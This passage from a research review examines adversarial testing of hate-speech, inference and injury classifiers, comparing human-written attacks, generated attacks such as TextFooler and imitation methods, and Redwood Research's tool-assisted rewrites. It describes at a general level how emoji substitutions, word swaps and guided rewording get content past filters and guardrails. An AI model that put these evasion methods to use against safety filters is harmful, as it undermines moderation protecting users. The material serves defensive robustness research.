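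Because the templates keep the wording the same when the target group changes, Wang and Song could also find a weakness that isn't visible in the overall scores. Two of the models missed hateful posts about women more often than otherwise identical posts about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations tended to describe the posts about women as personal dislike of an individual. A definition that named sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the difference. Someone writing one attack at a time would be unlikely to discover a difference of this size.

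Some of the remaining errors come from differing definitions of hate speech. Of the 26 posts that all four models got wrong, 24 abused an individual or a group that is not protected under HateCheck's definition. The models labelled these 24 as hate speech, which is a mistake under that definition but might be what a platform wants.

#### Emoji and other languages

For *Hatemoji*, Kirk and colleagues built a similar set of 3,930 posts, after studying 3,295 tweets to see how people used emoji to express hatred. They wrote seven tests and close variants of most posts, including versions with words in place of the emoji. Perspective correctly labelled 98% of one group of hateful posts when a word named the target, but only 14% when an emoji did. When emoji replaced both the word for the target and another important word, Perspective got none right, and the classifier trained on four rounds of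 human attacks got 3% right.

Training on emoji posts raised the first of these scores to 83% and the second to between 70% and 79%. Normalizing the text by replacing each emoji with a word might also help, but the same emoji can have several meanings. These results date from 2021, and newer models may well do better.

Templates can also be adapted to other languages, though not completely. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs that also have a harmless meaning, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the design to Southeast Asian languages.

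### What a high template score predicts

Röttger and colleagues warn that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can reveal particular weaknesses, but a good result rules out only the weakness tested. Vidgen and colleagues' last classifier labelled 95% of HateCheck's posts correctly, up from 60% for the first version, yet its macro F1 on the posts people wrote in the fourth round was 76. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but most of the gap probably reflects a real difference in performance. HateCheck's posts are short and plain, and the suggestions given to annotators in the second round covered many of the same weaknesses, so the classifier had in effect been trained on similar cases.

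The gap between template tests and ordinary posts looks even larger. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets chosen at random from a single day, and ran several classifiers on these tweets and on HateCheck. In English, Perspective's average precision was 95% on HateCheck and 10% on the tweets. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged posts that are hateful, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient.

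Much of that fall occurs because hateful posts are far rarer among the English tweets than in HateCheck. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In HateCheck, where 69% of posts are hateful, about 98% of its flags would be correct. Only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, so in 100,000 of them the classifier would catch 360 of the 400 hateful ones but also flag 4,980 harmless ones, and only 7% of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases. Evasion is better measured by the share of hateful posts the classifier misses, which doesn't depend on how common hate is.

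*HateDay* provides evidence that testing on the wrong mix of hate speech matters. Political hatred was common in the tweets, with the highest share in the German sample (66% of all hate), but rare in research datasets. It was also overrepresented among the posts that classifiers missed in ten of the twelve languages and countries. Detection was better where the targets that researchers study matched the targets of real hatred (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. Neither HateCheck's seven targets nor the priority groups that Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators include political groups, partly because many definitions of hate speech leave politics out.

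### How closely annotators resemble real haters

Annotators adjust their posts in response to the classifier's output, and Vidgen and colleagues point out that people evading classifiers on real platforms do the same. But annotators can try again without penalty, while someone on a real site may lose their account.

What annotators write also depends on their instructions. Three of the ten suggestions for hateful posts in the second round were kinds of misspelling, so the number of misspellings in that round is weak evidence of how often people would choose them. Several projects also discouraged ambiguity. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, told annotators to avoid the grey area of the definition, and Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. These choices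 make the labels reliable, but people who want to post hatred and deny it afterwards have good reason to use jokes.

Annotators also have different incentives from people who post hate speech. They need the classifier to be wrong and a colleague to agree with their label, but they don't need an audience to enjoy the post. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote one sentence that fooled the classifier and repeated it with different target groups, partly to raise their success rates, until the researchers banned the practice.

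A small team also develops shared habits. In the second round, the classifier did well on held-back posts by annotators whose other posts were in its training data, but substantially worse on posts by annotators whose work was not. It had learned something about the writers as well as about hate speech. Real evaders' posts won't be in the training data either, so the lower score better predicts how the classifier will perform against them.

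Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators can run out of ideas and start to write simple or unrealistic posts. Goldzycher and colleagues tried to prevent this in a German project with seven annotators. Without guidance, the annotators fooled the classifier with 41% of their posts. In later rounds, the researchers gave them translated posts from *Learning from the Worst*, newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged, and earlier posts to edit. Training on 800 examples from all four rounds raised accuracy on the German HateCheck by 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 800 unguided examples.

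In the last two rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' study, annotators took ideas from real hateful posts. This made their entries more like real hate speech, but not necessarily more like real attempts to evade a classifier, because people on a forum that welcomes hatred have little reason to disguise it. The annotators had to work out how to evade detection themselves, guided by one classifier's responses.

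The first classifier scored 45 on the posts that annotators wrote against it, but between 54 and 66 on the posts they wrote against its retrained successors, even though those later posts were harder for the successors. Some of what annotators discover is therefore specific to the classifier they attack, and an evader facing a different filter may need different attacks.

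## Do generated attacks prepare a classifier for later human ones?

Human attacks like those in the hate speech project make good training data, but they are expensive. If software could generate many more attacks from one round of human ones, developers would only need to pay people once. Sinha and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on one round of human attacks plus many generated ones, then measuring its accuracy on attacks that people wrote in later rounds.

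Most of their evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads a passage and a statement and decides how the two are related. For example, the passage might be "The butler joined the household in 1921, a year after the cook."

| Statement | Correct label |
|---|---|
| The cook arrived before the butler | Entailment (the passage makes it true) |
| The butler joined in 1919 | Contradiction (the passage makes it false) |
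| The butler disliked the cook | Neutral (the passage doesn't settle it) |

Nobody evades a filter this way, but the task has something that most filters lack, a public series of human attacks on successive models.

### Three rounds of human attacks

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label and asked them to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the workers saw the probability the model gave to each label. They had up to five tries per passage in the first round and up to ten in later rounds. When a statement fooled the model, two other people checked its label, and if they disagreed, a third person decided.

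| Round | Model under attack | Source of passages | Statements that fooled the model and passed checking | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

Each round's test set contains only statements that fooled the model and passed checking, so the original BERT-Large scored zero on the first round's set. Guessing scores 33% because the three labels appear in equal numbers. The training sets also include failed attempts. Sinha and colleagues treat all 16,946 first-round training examples as successful attacks, but by Nie and colleagues' figures, most of them did not fool the model.

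People changed their methods as the models improved. In a sample of 500 statements per round, the share that relied on numbers or dates fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third (17% according to the paper's text). More than half the statements in every round required outside knowledge or extra reasoning. One passage contrasted melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons were good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model accepted the statement. Software that swaps synonyms is unlikely to produce a statement like that.

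### Two ways to imitate people

*Trick Me If You Can* (2018), a study of attacks on question-answering systems, suggested training software to mimic people's edits. Sinha and colleagues later built two such generators. Both use T5, a language model about as good at the task as BERT-Large, so that any improvement would come from the attacks and not from a better model's knowledge.

The simpler method is Direct Imitation (DI). T5 learns to produce the statement that a person wrote for a given passage and label. After training on the first round, it generates many new statements for the same passages. The classifier, which has already trained on the human attacks, then trains on these new statements. Each statement keeps the label that T5 received, whether or not it fits.

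The second method, Imitation + Controlled Exploration (ICE), tries to keep the labels correct:

1. T5 learns both to write statements like the human ones and to label them.
2. A very small classifier learns to predict the label from T5's activations, the numbers that T5 computes as it processes text.
3. T5 begins a new statement. Before it adds each word or fragment of a word, the software adjusts T5's weights ten times to make the small classifier more confident in the intended label.
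4. When the statement is complete, the software restores T5's original weights and moves on to the next one.

ICE recombines pieces of human attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about a resort at Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

Sinha and colleagues compared these methods with three that don't learn how people attack. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words in a human statement, and BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT, as BAE does. CT-GAN trains a generator and a classifier against each other, so the generator learns to write statements the classifier gets wrong.

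These methods often make the label wrong, because changing a single word can change the answer in language inference. TextFooler changed the "director" of a film to its "headmaster", which made a true statement false. CT-GAN mostly copied phrases from the passage. Copied phrases are nearly always true, so they are mislabeled when the intended label is contradiction or neutral, and a classifier trained on them learns to reject what the passage says.

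### Accuracy on later rounds

The table shows the percentage of statements that BERT-Large labelled correctly after each kind of training. All the generated attacks came from the first round or from ordinary examples, so the second and third rounds were new to the classifier.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples and first-round human attacks (baseline) | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
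| Baseline + TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Baseline + BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Baseline + CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Baseline + DI | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Baseline + ICE | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| Baseline + DI, imitating ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Baseline + ICE, imitating ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |

ICE raised accuracy by about 11 points on the second round and 10.5 on the third. Sinha and colleagues also trained BERT-Large without ICE on human attacks from both the first and second rounds, and it scored 38.4 on the third. Imitations of the first round therefore raised third-round accuracy about as much as 45,460 more human examples did. When ICE imitated both rounds, the third-round score rose to 42.8.

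Training on TextFooler's attacks lowered the classifier's score by 20 points on the first round of human attacks and by nearly 5 on the second, but raised it by 0.9 on the third. Training on BERT-Attack's raised it by 1.9. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention these gains, and states that methods of this kind "are unable to improve robustness to future real attacks".

They are weak evidence in any case. The third-round test has 1,200 statements, so 0.9 points is about eleven of them. The baseline also scores below the 33% expected from guessing, because the test consists of statements chosen to mislead similar models. A classifier can therefore raise its score by getting worse at the task and answering more randomly. This seems to have happened in the last row of the table, where the score is close to 33% on every round and the apparent third-round gain is four points. Roughly four of the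 10.5 points that ICE gains on the third round likewise only bring the classifier up to chance.

#### The cost on ordinary text

| Training | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 90% | 86% |
| Baseline (with first-round human attacks) | 82% | 77% |
| Baseline + TextFooler | 13% | 7% |
| Baseline + DI | 74% | 69% |
| Baseline + ICE | 75% | 66% |

SNLI and MNLI are large collections of non-adversarial examples. After training on TextFooler's output, the classifier scored far below chance on them, so it had learned systematically wrong answers. About half of TextFooler's statements had the wrong label, but DI's labels were even less accurate and did not cause such a drop. Something else must have contributed, possibly a fault in the TextFooler training run. The TextFooler results are therefore poor evidence of what carefully prepared synonym attacks would do.

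Imitation also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. If a filter had the same figures as the MNLI column and one message in a hundred was an attack, ICE's gain of 10 or 11 points on attacks would raise overall accuracy by about 0.1 points, while the loss on ordinary messages would lower it by about 11.

A developer may be able to avoid most of that loss by training on ordinary examples and attacks together. Nie and colleagues did this when they added all three rounds of human attacks to BERT's training data, and its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell by about one point or less. Sinha and colleagues trained on ordinary examples first and attacks afterwards, which makes a model more likely to forget what it learned at the start.

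### Much smaller effects on hate speech

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with hate speech that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had written over several rounds to fool successive classifiers. They trained on the first two rounds, generated attacks from the second, and tested on the second, third and fourth. The scores are AUROC.

| Training | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
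| Human posts from rounds 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| + TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| + DI | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| + ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

DI had the best score on the round it imitated but did no better than the baseline on later rounds. ICE gained 0.02 on each later round, about the same as the standard errors across three training runs (0.024 and 0.018), so the gains may be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports rises from 0.76 to 0.84 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but the first came from DI and the second from ICE.

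TextFooler did no serious harm to hate-speech detection. Replacing a word with a near-synonym often changes whether a statement follows from a passage, but less often changes whether a post is hateful. Sinha and colleagues suggest that word swaps helped slightly on the second round because half of its posts were small edits of other posts.

For a toxicity filter, the hate-speech results deserve more weight than the larger ones from language inference, because the task is much closer. The hate-speech results suggest that generated imitations prepare a classifier well for more attacks of the kind it has already seen, and perhaps slightly for new kinds.

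### Can a developer pick the useful generator in advance?

Training a classifier on each generator's output is slow, so developers would like a quick way to tell which attacks will help. Researchers commonly use label accuracy, success rate or similarity to human attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these measures identified the useful generators.

| Generator | Correct labels | Success rate against the original classifier | Change in second-round accuracy after training |
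|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 96% | −4.6 points |
| DI | 39% | 76% | +6.6 points |
| ICE | 78% | 78% | +10.9 points |

(The success rate counts only attacks with correct labels.)

TextFooler had the highest success rate and did harm. Its statements were also more similar to second-round human attacks than DI's were, according to an automatic measure that compares collections of text. This similarity is understandable because TextFooler keeps most of the words a person wrote. However, changing the remaining words can make the label wrong.

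DI's usefulness is harder to explain, because only 39% of its labels were correct and random labels would be correct about a third of the time. The researchers rated only 100 statements per generator themselves, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. For human attacks, Nie and colleagues found that statements that had fooled the model and passed label checking were much better training data than unchecked ones. Label accuracy may therefore help a developer choose among attacks from the same source, but not choose the best source.

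Sinha and colleagues also correlated these three measures with the accuracy of the resulting classifiers. None of the correlations was statistically significant, though some were large, including −0.76 between an attack set's success rate and second-round accuracy. The reported significance levels imply that the correlations for success rate and label accuracy are based on only three or four sets of attacks. With so few, even a strong relationship would usually not be significant.

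#### How many human attacks does imitation need?

To find out, the researchers trained the DI generator on smaller samples of first-round attacks and had it write 10,000 statements each time.

| Human attacks used to train the generator | Generated statements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
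| 1,024 | 10,000 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 8,192 | 10,000 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| All 16,946 | 10,000 | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| All 16,946 | 850,000 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

The paper mentions both 500 and 1,000 as sufficient. The larger figure is safer, because with 500 the classifier did worse than the baseline on the second round and stayed below chance on the third.

In the paper's version of this table, the scores in the last row appear to be for 10,000 generated statements. But another table in the paper gives those same scores for 850,000 statements, and gives the lower scores shown here for 10,000. If the second table is right, adding human attacks beyond about 1,000 had no clear benefit, and the final improvement came from generating more text. Accuracy fell again at 1.6 million generated statements.

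A developer who has only 1,000 human attacks can't count on the same gains, though, because the researchers restricted only the generator. The classifier had already trained on all 16,946 human examples.

### A forecast based on three classifiers

A generated attack that makes poor training data might still be a good test. Sinha and colleagues measured how often several sets of attacks succeeded against BERT-Large before it trained on any human attacks, after it trained on one round of them, and after two. None of these versions had trained on third-round attacks, which can therefore stand in for the future attacks that a developer wants to forecast.

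| Attacks | No human rounds | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-round human attacks | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| TextFooler | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| DI | 76% | 87% | 79% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 88% |

From the first version of the classifier to the last, the success rate of the human attacks fell by 9 percentage points and TextFooler's by 2. A developer who relied on TextFooler would have seen less than a quarter of the improvement. TextFooler's rate also started so close to 100% that the developer couldn't have used it to tell whether the classifier was getting slightly worse.

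TextFooler correctly ranks the last version as the best. Across the three versions, its success rates have a correlation of 0.87 with those of the human attacks, but this is weak evidence of predictive value because it rests on so few statements. Only 51 of the 100 TextFooler statements that the researchers rated had correct labels, so the three percentages correspond to 49, 50 and 48 successes out of 51. If one more statement had fooled the last version, the correlation would have dropped to 0.50. With only three pairs of numbers, a correlation of at least 0.87, positive or negative, would arise by chance about a third of the time.

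The imitated attacks did worse as a test. ICE's success rate rose by 10 points while the human attacks' success rate fell, a correlation of −0.50. A developer who used ICE to monitor progress would have concluded that training on human attacks had made the classifier easier to fool. The generator that was most useful for training was therefore misleading as a test, although three versions are too few to establish that it generally would be.

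The table shows that success rates for generated and human attacks can move by very different amounts, or in opposite directions. We can't reliably estimate predictive value from it, and it is little help in choosing between competing products, because all three classifiers are the same model at different stages of training.

### Testing with new attackers

Sinha and colleagues collected no new human attacks. The attacks in the second and third rounds were several years old, and the people who wrote them had been trying to fool RoBERTa models, not the classifiers trained on imitations. People attacking those classifiers could have looked for their remaining weaknesses.

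*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), an earlier study of question answering, did bring in new attackers. The researchers trained a generator on ordinary questions and on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. The generator wrote new questions about Wikipedia passages, and six models tried to answer them. If at least five models agreed with the intended answer to a question, the researchers kept it. If fewer did but at least two agreed with one another, the researchers replaced the intended answer with theirs. They discarded the remaining questions.

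They then randomly assigned crowdworkers to one of four models without telling them which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each valid question that fooled the model. The next table compares the results with the models' scores on earlier human attacks written against RoBERTa. F1 here measures how closely the words in a model's answer match those in the correct answer.

| Training data | F1 on old human attacks | New questions that fooled the model |
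|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| + human attacks | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| + human attacks and 315,000 generated questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| + human attacks and 1.8 million generated questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the smaller set of generated questions halved the attackers' success rate. This is better evidence than Sinha and colleagues' that imitation can help against people who adapt.

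It also shows that even old human attacks can be a poor guide to how much a classifier has improved. Training on human attacks doubled the F1 score on the old attacks but lowered the new attackers' success rate by only three points, perhaps because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. Adding generated questions raised F1 by just five more points but reduced the new attackers' success rate much more. The last two models were practically tied on the old attacks, so a developer with only those attacks would have had no reason to suspect a difference between them. Yet workers fooled one noticeably more often, though some of that difference may be chance.

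### Evidence from more classifiers

To measure directly how well results against generated attacks predict results against human ones, researchers would need to test dozens of classifiers on generated attacks and new human ones, then calculate how closely the two sets of results agree. No published study appears to have done this for text filters, so the existing evidence is indirect and comes from several kinds of study.

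*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* tested 19 models on many datasets. Among the models that did well on ordinary language inference, the best score was 98% on a test built from simple word substitutions. On the three rounds of human attacks, the best scores were 66%, 53.5% and 49.6%. A model can score almost perfectly on the word-substitution test and still have serious weaknesses that people can find.

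*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between resistance to attacks and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. It was close to zero for the smaller of two LLaMA 2 models, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. Unfamiliar text isn't the same as human attacks, but if the direction of the correlation depends on the model, developers can't assume that a correlation found for another classifier holds for their own. An earlier survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), cited evidence that resistance to artificial changes may bring little benefit under natural ones, and called for more research on how the two are related in text.

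Training may not even transfer from one kind of generated attack to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that rank search results or score chatbot answers. Stronger training against word swaps consistently improved resistance to them, but its effect on resistance to attacks that insert extra content was often weak or mixed, and sometimes harmful.

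Using a large language model to write the attacks doesn't remove the problem. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to edit inference examples so that their labels changed, then trained a classifier on the results. The average error rate across six kinds of edit fell from 16.8% to 9.4% on the original generated set, but only from 15.0% to 12.1% on a new generated set. The improvement was less than half as large on the new set, even though neither set involved human attackers.

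*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write questions about medical advice and self-harm, based on documented cases of harm. In some tests, chatbots failed on these up to five times as often as on questions written by people. However, the human questions came from existing datasets, not from people trying to make those chatbots fail. The result supports using generated questions to find failures, but it doesn't show that these questions predict human attacks.

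#### Combined scores hide the comparison

Some benchmarks include both kinds of attack but report them together. Wang and colleagues' AdvGLUE benchmark has 4,978 test examples, of which only 193 came from Nie and colleagues' human attacks. A model could improve considerably on the whole benchmark without getting any better at those 193.

Guardrail tests can have the same imbalance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones that presented requests in a professional context. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Since nine tenths of the prompts were public, the overall ranking mainly reflected performance on those. Qwen3Guard-8B may have done worse on the new prompts because it had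 trained on the public ones or similar prompts, or because professional framing makes harmful requests harder to detect. The test can't separate these explanations because the 145 prompts were both new and professionally framed.

Researchers still publish success rates for the older attack programs. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that TextFooler succeeded in 92% of its attacks on Perspective, with an average of 429 queries, while software that paraphrased whole sentences succeeded in 84%, with an average of 18. The figures can be used to compare the two programs, but without human attacks on the same filter, they can't show which program better predicts what people would do.

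#### Repeating the experiment with current models

No one appears to have repeated Sinha and colleagues' experiment with today's large language models. The experiment used BERT-Large, a 2018 model that scored close to chance on the later rounds even after training on imitated attacks. A model that already answers most of those statements correctly has less to gain from such training, and it might tolerate wrong labels better or worse than BERT-Large did.

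Reusing the same human attacks could also give current models an advantage, because they may have learned many of the facts that the attackers hoped a model would lack, even if they were not trained on the attacks themselves. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo, an open language model, and found the passages for 72% of first-round entries and 71% of second-round ones, but only 1% to 4% of the long statements written about those passages. New passages would reduce this advantage. New attackers, assigned to models at random as in the question-answering study, would show whether the gains hold when people try to get around them.

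## An injury filter attacked by hand, by paraphrase and with software help

Software can help people attack a classifier by rewording attacks they have already written or by suggesting changes as they write. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested one classifier with both methods and with attacks that people wrote unaided.

The researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wanted to know whether adversarial training could almost eliminate one kind of failure. They were concerned about future AI systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and they tested the method on fan fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which the classifier had to block if it introduced an injury to any character. Implied injuries counted, as did past deaths that a character mentioned.

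Blocking a sentence did little harm, because the language model could write another. The researchers could therefore block anything that scored above about 0.2%, although at that threshold the classifier also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. A filter for messages written by people would be unusable if it blocked a quarter of the harmless ones.

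### Three sources of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote story snippets by hand. They could see the classifier's exact score and submit a text if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. In the second round, GPT-3, a large language model, rewrote the human attacks with new names and details but the same key events. The researchers kept only the rewrites the classifier accepted, and people checked those for injuries. In the third round, contractors rewrote violent snippets with the help of a software tool.

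| Source | Training examples | Labelled injurious | Approximate number injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

All these texts got past the version of the classifier being attacked at the time, so each percentage is the share of apparent successes that were valid. In the rest, readers found no clear injury. Counting every paraphrase that got past as a success would have overstated the classifier's failures almost fivefold.

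In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explained that paraphrasing was still worthwhile because people can check a text for injuries much faster than they can write a new attack. He said the team had tried several automatic attacks but didn't rely on them, because software could lower a text's score but couldn't reliably detect whether the text still contained an injury. If a model had been able to do that, the researchers would have used it as the classifier.

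The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on one, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. TextFooler searches in much the same way, but here a person decided which changes kept the meaning.

In an example from the paper, the score fell from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes. It rose twice when the writer edited the text by hand, once from 0.6% to 7%, but further suggestions from the tool lowered it again.

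The contractors also learned which of their attacks were valid, because the researchers showed them how other people had labelled some. The share of submissions labelled injurious rose from 40% to 70% during the third round. The crowdworkers who attacked film reviews for Mozes and colleagues didn't get this feedback, and many of their successful attacks had changed the review's sentiment.

### What each round of training added

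Ziegler and colleagues trained the first of four classifiers only on ordinary story snippets. For the next three, they added the hand-written attacks, then the paraphrases, then the tool-assisted rewrites. Each time, they removed the same number of ordinary snippets, so no classifier had the advantage of more training data.

Contractors then attacked all four classifiers with the tool for two weeks. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one, and other people checked the results for injuries. The time to failure is the total time spent on a classifier divided by the number of confirmed failures. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool on the first and last classifiers.

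| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to make the classifier fail, but the software tool offset most of that gain. With the tool, contractors needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes without it against the original. The tool made them 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, whereas an informal trial with a single contractor had suggested a tenfold speedup.

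It is less clear how much of the gain came from the paraphrases. Failures took longer to find after every round of training, including the paraphrase round, but the paper charts the times for the two middle classifiers without giving the figures. In the third round, while the contractors were still collecting training data, they needed 13 minutes per attack against a classifier trained on the hand-written attacks and the paraphrases, and 22 minutes after the researchers retrained it on the first batch of tool-assisted rewrites. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the slowdown in tool-assisted attacks came from training on earlier ones.

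Results on past attacks also depend on the classifier's training data. Each classifier missed very few held-out attacks of the kinds it had trained on, so the paraphrase round did improve detection of GPT-3 paraphrases. Each classifier necessarily missed all the tool-assisted rewrites in the set aimed at it during the two-week test, but later versions missed fewer of the rewrites aimed at other classifiers than earlier versions did. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so training had removed some old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

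The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had fooled, and their average severity tended to fall with more training. The most severe attack on the original classifier described a character who had lost a hand, while the most severe one on the final classifier only hinted that somebody's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and ten texts per classifier, and it can't isolate the effect of the paraphrases.

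A mistake in the set-up may have made the final classifier look weaker than it was. The people who checked the attacks were supposed to have an "Unsure" option, but a misunderstanding with the labelling company meant they had to answer yes or no, so many borderline texts counted as failures. Because contractors produced more borderline texts against the stronger classifiers, a stricter standard for counting failures would probably have lengthened the time to failure most for those classifiers.

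### Why time to failure differs from a success rate

A success rate requires a count of attempts, and it isn't clear what counts as an attempt when a person edits a text. Someone who changes 40 words before fooling the classifier may have made one attempt or 40. Time to failure avoids this problem because it includes all the minutes spent, even those on texts the contractor gave up on.

A success rate also depends on when the tester stops. If attackers find failures at a steady average pace, the chance of finding at least one within t minutes is

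1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the average time to failure. The next table applies this to contractors without the tool, for whom T was 20 minutes before training and 44 minutes after.

| Time allowed | Chance of a failure before training | Chance of a failure after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 49% |
| 4 hours | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The classifiers are the same in every row, but a tester would report a large improvement if they allowed half an hour and almost none if they allowed four hours. TextFooler reached the same limit in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

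Time is also a closer measure of the effort an attack takes. Doubling the time needed to find a successful text doubles the work for an attacker who needs a new text for every message, but it hardly matters to a spammer who can send one successful text a million times.

The measure depends on the attackers' skill and tools, though, and it counts a faint hint of an injury as much as a violent death. The contractors could also see exact scores, so the figures of 20 and 44 minutes don't predict how long a real evader would need.

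### Almost no change on ordinary text

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written to fool them. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| + hand-written attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

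Adversarial training brought no visible benefit or harm here, whereas it did visible harm in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. With only two or three misses per classifier, the test could not have detected even a halving of the true miss rate.

The original classifier caught 99.9% of injuries in ordinary text, yet people could get past it in 20 minutes without any help. The researchers estimated that a story generator with this filter would produce an injury about three times in 100,000 sentences, so someone checking its output at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find one. The failure rate on ordinary text, where nobody is trying to fool the classifier, can be tiny even if deliberate attacks are easy.

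### The team's reassessment

Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A month later, posting as dmz (2022), he wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's first blog post about the project had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They had hoped to build a classifier whose failures they could no longer find, and had fallen far short.

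The post kept the measured times but changed what they appear to mean. The team had also tested the final classifier with the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, and it labelled more than 99% of the held-back tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had judged most texts of this kind injurious. The classifier had therefore not learned to recognize these injuries with any confidence. At a threshold of 0.2%, it could block a text without that confidence, because raising the text's score from 0.1% to 0.3% is enough.

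dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attacks, such as the odd wording that the tool tends to produce. If so, the longer times partly reflect the work of finding wording that looked less like an earlier attack. Somebody who used a different method might not have been slowed down at all.

Some of the remaining failures were blatant. Using the rewriting tool, a researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies a violent death, but which the classifier gave only a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. Contractors had rarely found such blatant failures, and according to the post, their instructions were the reason. The team had told them to make the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, which encouraged them to write borderline cases. The team had also updated the classifier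 only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks.

The post also warns against the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training can't produce a robust classifier. Poor training choices or the model's small size could explain the results. The classifier had 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to understand many of the texts it missed.

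### What rewriting a known attack can test

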